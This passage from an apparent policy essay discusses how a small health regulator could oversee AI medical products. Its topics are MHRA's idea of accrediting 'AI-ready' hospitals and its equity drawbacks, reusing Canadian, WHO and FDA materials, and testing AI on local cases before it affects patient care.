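The commission considered accrediting hospitals as "AI-ready", meaning they have the systems and staff to use AI safely, and giving them new products earlier. MHRA's *Summary minutes* (2026) record that the idea was meant to prompt discussion and was not under active development. A small regulator could monitor a few such hospitals more closely than it could monitor hundreds. But those hospitals probably have the most doctors already, so the places with the best reason to use AI would get it last. That would fit badly with the aim, in MHRA's *National Commission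 into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), that AI should reduce inequality in health care. A regulator could reserve some of the early access for poorly staffed clinics and send a monitoring team with the software.

Much of the paperwork already exists. Canada publishes its questionnaire under an open license, so another country can reuse it and change the scoring. Purchase contracts can include the Canadian rule that the government may test a supplier's software. Local university researchers can serve as expert reviewers. WHO's assessments of tuberculosis software, the FDA's authorizations and the published terms of Utah's pilots can shorten a list of products or supply a first draft of the conditions. If the MHRA adopts the commission's plan for a public, searchable record of device safety, regulators abroad could check it for reports of harm before approving the same product.

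The first and fifth questions need local answers. Someone has to visit the clinics to find out what patients get now, and run the AI on local cases, without letting it affect anyone's care, before it makes any decisions. Several hundred cases may be enough to reveal a badly set threshold, though not a rare harm. A regulator with two employees should spend most of their time on this work and borrow nearly everything else from other countries.
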